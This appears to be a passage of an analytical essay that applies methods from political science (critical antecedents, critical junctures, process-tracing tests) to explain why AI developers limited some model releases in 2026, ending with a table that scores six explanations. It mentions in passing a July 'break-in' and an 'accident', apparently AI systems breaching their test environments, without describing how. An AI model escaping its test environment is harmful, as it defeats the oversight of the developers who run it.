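Any condition that helps explain adoption can itself be explained by earlier conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a safety review at each stage of a model's life, partly because of the July break-in. It already had a committee that could halt releases, which two attorneys general had made harder to abolish. They had authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and it began as a charity because of what its founders believed in 2015. Each step is plausible, and somebody could call any of them the real cause. Going back further makes the explanation less useful, because the founders' beliefs in 2015 preceded every decision OpenAI has made since, including the careless ones.

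In *Informative Regress* (2010), the political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons proposed sorting earlier conditions into categories by what each contributes to a later divergence between cases, rather than setting a date before which causes stop counting. The examples below apply their categories to the 2026 break-ins.

| Kind of earlier condition | What it contributes | Possible example |
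|---|---|---|
| Descriptive context | Background to the story, with no causal role | The year a company was founded |
| Background similarity | Something the cases share, so it can't explain why they diverged | All four developers tested their models' cyber abilities |
| Rival hypothesis | Would explain the divergence without the later event | OpenAI's leaders were already going to tighten controls as models improved |
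| Critical antecedent | Combines with the later event to produce the divergence | OpenAI already monitored some internal use and had a committee that could halt releases |

Only critical antecedents justify looking further back in time. To identify one, a researcher asks what would have happened with the condition but not the event, and with the event but not the condition. OpenAI had the committee and some monitoring in June but did not stop its research systems. Google had an accident without such a committee, and nothing visibly changed. A critical antecedent would produce this pattern, but with only two companies, it could easily have another cause. If OpenAI was tightening standards as its models improved, as it says, the rival hypothesis is at least partly true.

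### Critical junctures

The event in Slater and Simmons's scheme is a critical juncture, which *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. Constraints loosen, leaders have more options, and the option they choose starts a path-dependent process that narrows later choices. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that historians of whole countries often explain what happened in such periods by earlier conditions, which leaves little room for the decisions themselves.

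A critical juncture is specific to an institution, which may be a single corporation, so the summer of 2026 may have been one for OpenAI but not for Google. OpenAI had real alternatives after the break-in. It could have repaired the test environment and carried on, much as Meta blamed its own accident on a misconfiguration. These alternatives make it more plausible that the people in charge affected the outcome.

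It is too early to say whether the period qualifies as a critical juncture, because a juncture has to be brief compared with the process it starts. OpenAI's changes ran from July to November, and by early December the new requirements were only a few weeks old. The period will look like a critical juncture if the company still reviews models at each stage in 2030, but like an interruption if it drops the reviews when competition gets tighter. A chapter by David Collier in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* similarly separates antecedent conditions, a cleavage or shock, the juncture, its aftermath and its legacy, and OpenAI's case has so far reached the aftermath.

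Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, a cause that has been building up for a long time passes a threshold and produces a sudden change. Models' hacking skills have been growing for years, so OpenAI might have tightened its controls in 2026 even without the July break-in. The break-in would then have affected when OpenAI tightened them more than whether it did. People who emphasise accidents and people who emphasise capabilities disagree mainly about this. OpenAI's record can't settle the disagreement, because the break-in and the warning about Astra came only weeks apart.

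They also insist that a juncture need not end in change. An institution can nearly change and then return to its old ways, and a study that leaves out these near misses has chosen its cases by outcome. Two possible near misses are Google's accident in May and OpenAI's removal of Altman in 2023, when for five days the company might have ended up under different leadership. Most near misses at AI developers are probably unknown, because a company has little reason to announce that it considered restricting a model and decided not to.

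### Tracing one decision: GPT-5.6

Comparison between companies is not the only method. Process tracing looks inside a single case for evidence that one explanation would lead us to expect and others would not. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), sets out four tests, which differ in how much a pass or a failure proves:

| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
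| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | Still in the running | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weakened |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

In a hoop test, a suspect must meet some condition to stay under suspicion, such as having been in town on the day of the murder, but many innocent people were in town too. In a smoking-gun test, a suspect caught holding the gun is presumably guilty, but one without a gun may have thrown it away.

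GPT-5.6 suits the method because OpenAI and its chief executive both commented on why the release was limited. One hypothesis is that OpenAI limited the model because it had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. This hypothesis must pass a hoop test, since it can only be true if the model crossed the threshold. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports OpenAI's statement that the model did not. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete, working attack by itself. The hypothesis therefore fails, assuming OpenAI tested the model properly and reported the result honestly.

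The model's abilities may still have contributed to the decision without crossing that threshold. Telegraph India reports that OpenAI said it chose stronger safeguards and a phased rollout partly because test scores can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Nearly conclusive evidence supports the hypothesis that the government caused the restriction. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request. Altman had already told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, reported the arrangement the day before OpenAI introduced the model. *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* adds that the discussions involved Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and two White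 House offices that deal with cybersecurity and science policy.

Collier stresses that how much evidence proves depends on what else we assume. He uses a Sherlock Holmes story in which an unusual surgical knife is found beside a dead racehorse trainer. The knife proves that the trainer meant to harm the horse if nobody would carry one innocently, but it is only weak evidence if carrying one is just a little odd. How much OpenAI's statement proves also depends on such assumptions. A company short of computing power might blame the government for a delay. But OpenAI openly criticized the arrangement and risked annoying officials by describing it, so it seems unlikely that the company made up its explanation.

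Together, the news reports about the memo are weaker evidence than they appear. McNeal and *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* both attribute their accounts to The Information, and IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* cites unnamed reports. OpenAI's own statement is better confirmation.

IBTimes UK also likens the limited release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which raises the possibility of imitation. The government's request is enough to explain the release without imitation, though officials may have had Mythos in mind. If the government had become willing to control access to powerful models, we would also expect it to have acted against other developers, a side effect that Collier calls an auxiliary outcome. Two weeks earlier, it had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By itself, that order is only weak evidence,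 or a "straw in the wind", but it supports the same explanation.

Proving that the government made the request does not rule out every other explanation. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a supplement to Collier's article, points out that rival hypotheses sometimes exclude each other and sometimes operate independently. Here, one may also help explain another, since officials presumably made the request because of what the model could do. OpenAI's traits may also have mattered, because another company might have refused a formally voluntary request.

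Process tracing works here because OpenAI and its chief executive left a record, but for most releases nobody outside the company knows who argued for what. For instance, even after Kolter's testimony, nobody can test whether a danger, a missing document or an overdue report prompted his committee's two requests for delay.

### Six explanations and six releases

Adoption is easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a reasonable observer would have expected it to release models faster. Instead, within two months it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It is now easy to say that Amodei's beliefs mattered more than the pledge, but it would have been just as easy to attribute a fast release to the dropped pledge.

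One way to limit hindsight bias is to write down a simple rule for each explanation and apply it to every release, including the ones it gets wrong. The table below does this for six releases. The author chose the rules knowing the outcomes, and no published study makes these predictions. "Limited" means the general public could not use the model at first, and "public" means it could, even if the developer restricted dangerous abilities. A dash means the rule gives no clear prediction.

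- Commercial incentives: developers release to the public because rivals are close behind. A developer with a clear lead could do either.
- Governance: a developer limits a model if a body outside management has formal power over safety or over the choice of directors.
- Leaders' beliefs: a developer limits a model if its leader has recently argued in public for caution or warned of catastrophe.
- Path dependence: a developer repeats what it did with its previous leading model.
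- Government pressure: American developers limit their leading models after the executive order of June 2026, but not before.
- Triggers: a developer limits a model that is known to have dangerous cyber abilities.

| Release | Commercial incentives | Governance | Leaders' beliefs | Path dependence | Government pressure | Triggers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | – | Limited | Limited | Public | Public | Limited | Limited to about 50 organisations |
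| GPT-5.5, April | Public | Limited | Public | Public | Public | Limited | Public |
| GPT-5.6, June | Public | Limited | Public | Public | Limited | Limited | Limited to about 20 partners for 13 days |
| Grok 4.5, July | Public | Public | Limited | Public | Limited | – | Public, with no reported preview |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Public | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited, with wider access planned within days |
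| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Public | Public | Limited | Public | Limited | – | Apparently limited, and still in its evaluation period a month later |

Governance correctly predicts four of five releases. Leaders' beliefs, path dependence and government pressure each correctly predict three of five, triggers three of four, and commercial incentives two of four. These counts exclude Argon because it is unclear whether safety explains its evaluation period.

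Governance's top score is weak evidence that it predicts adoption. Someone tossing a coin for each of the five releases would get at least four right 19% of the time, and at least one of six people doing this independently would succeed 71% of the time. The governance rule also gets GPT-5.6 right for the wrong reason, since the evidence points to the government, not OpenAI's committee, as the cause. The rule is lenient toward Anthropic, whose trust can choose directors but can't block a release. A stricter rule that required the power to block a release would have wrongly predicted a public release for Mythos Preview.

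The ranking also depends heavily on how Astra is classified. OpenAI planned to make most paying customers wait only a few days, so one could fairly count the release as public. Commercial incentives would then rank first, with three of four predictions correct, ahead of governance with three of five and triggers with two of four.
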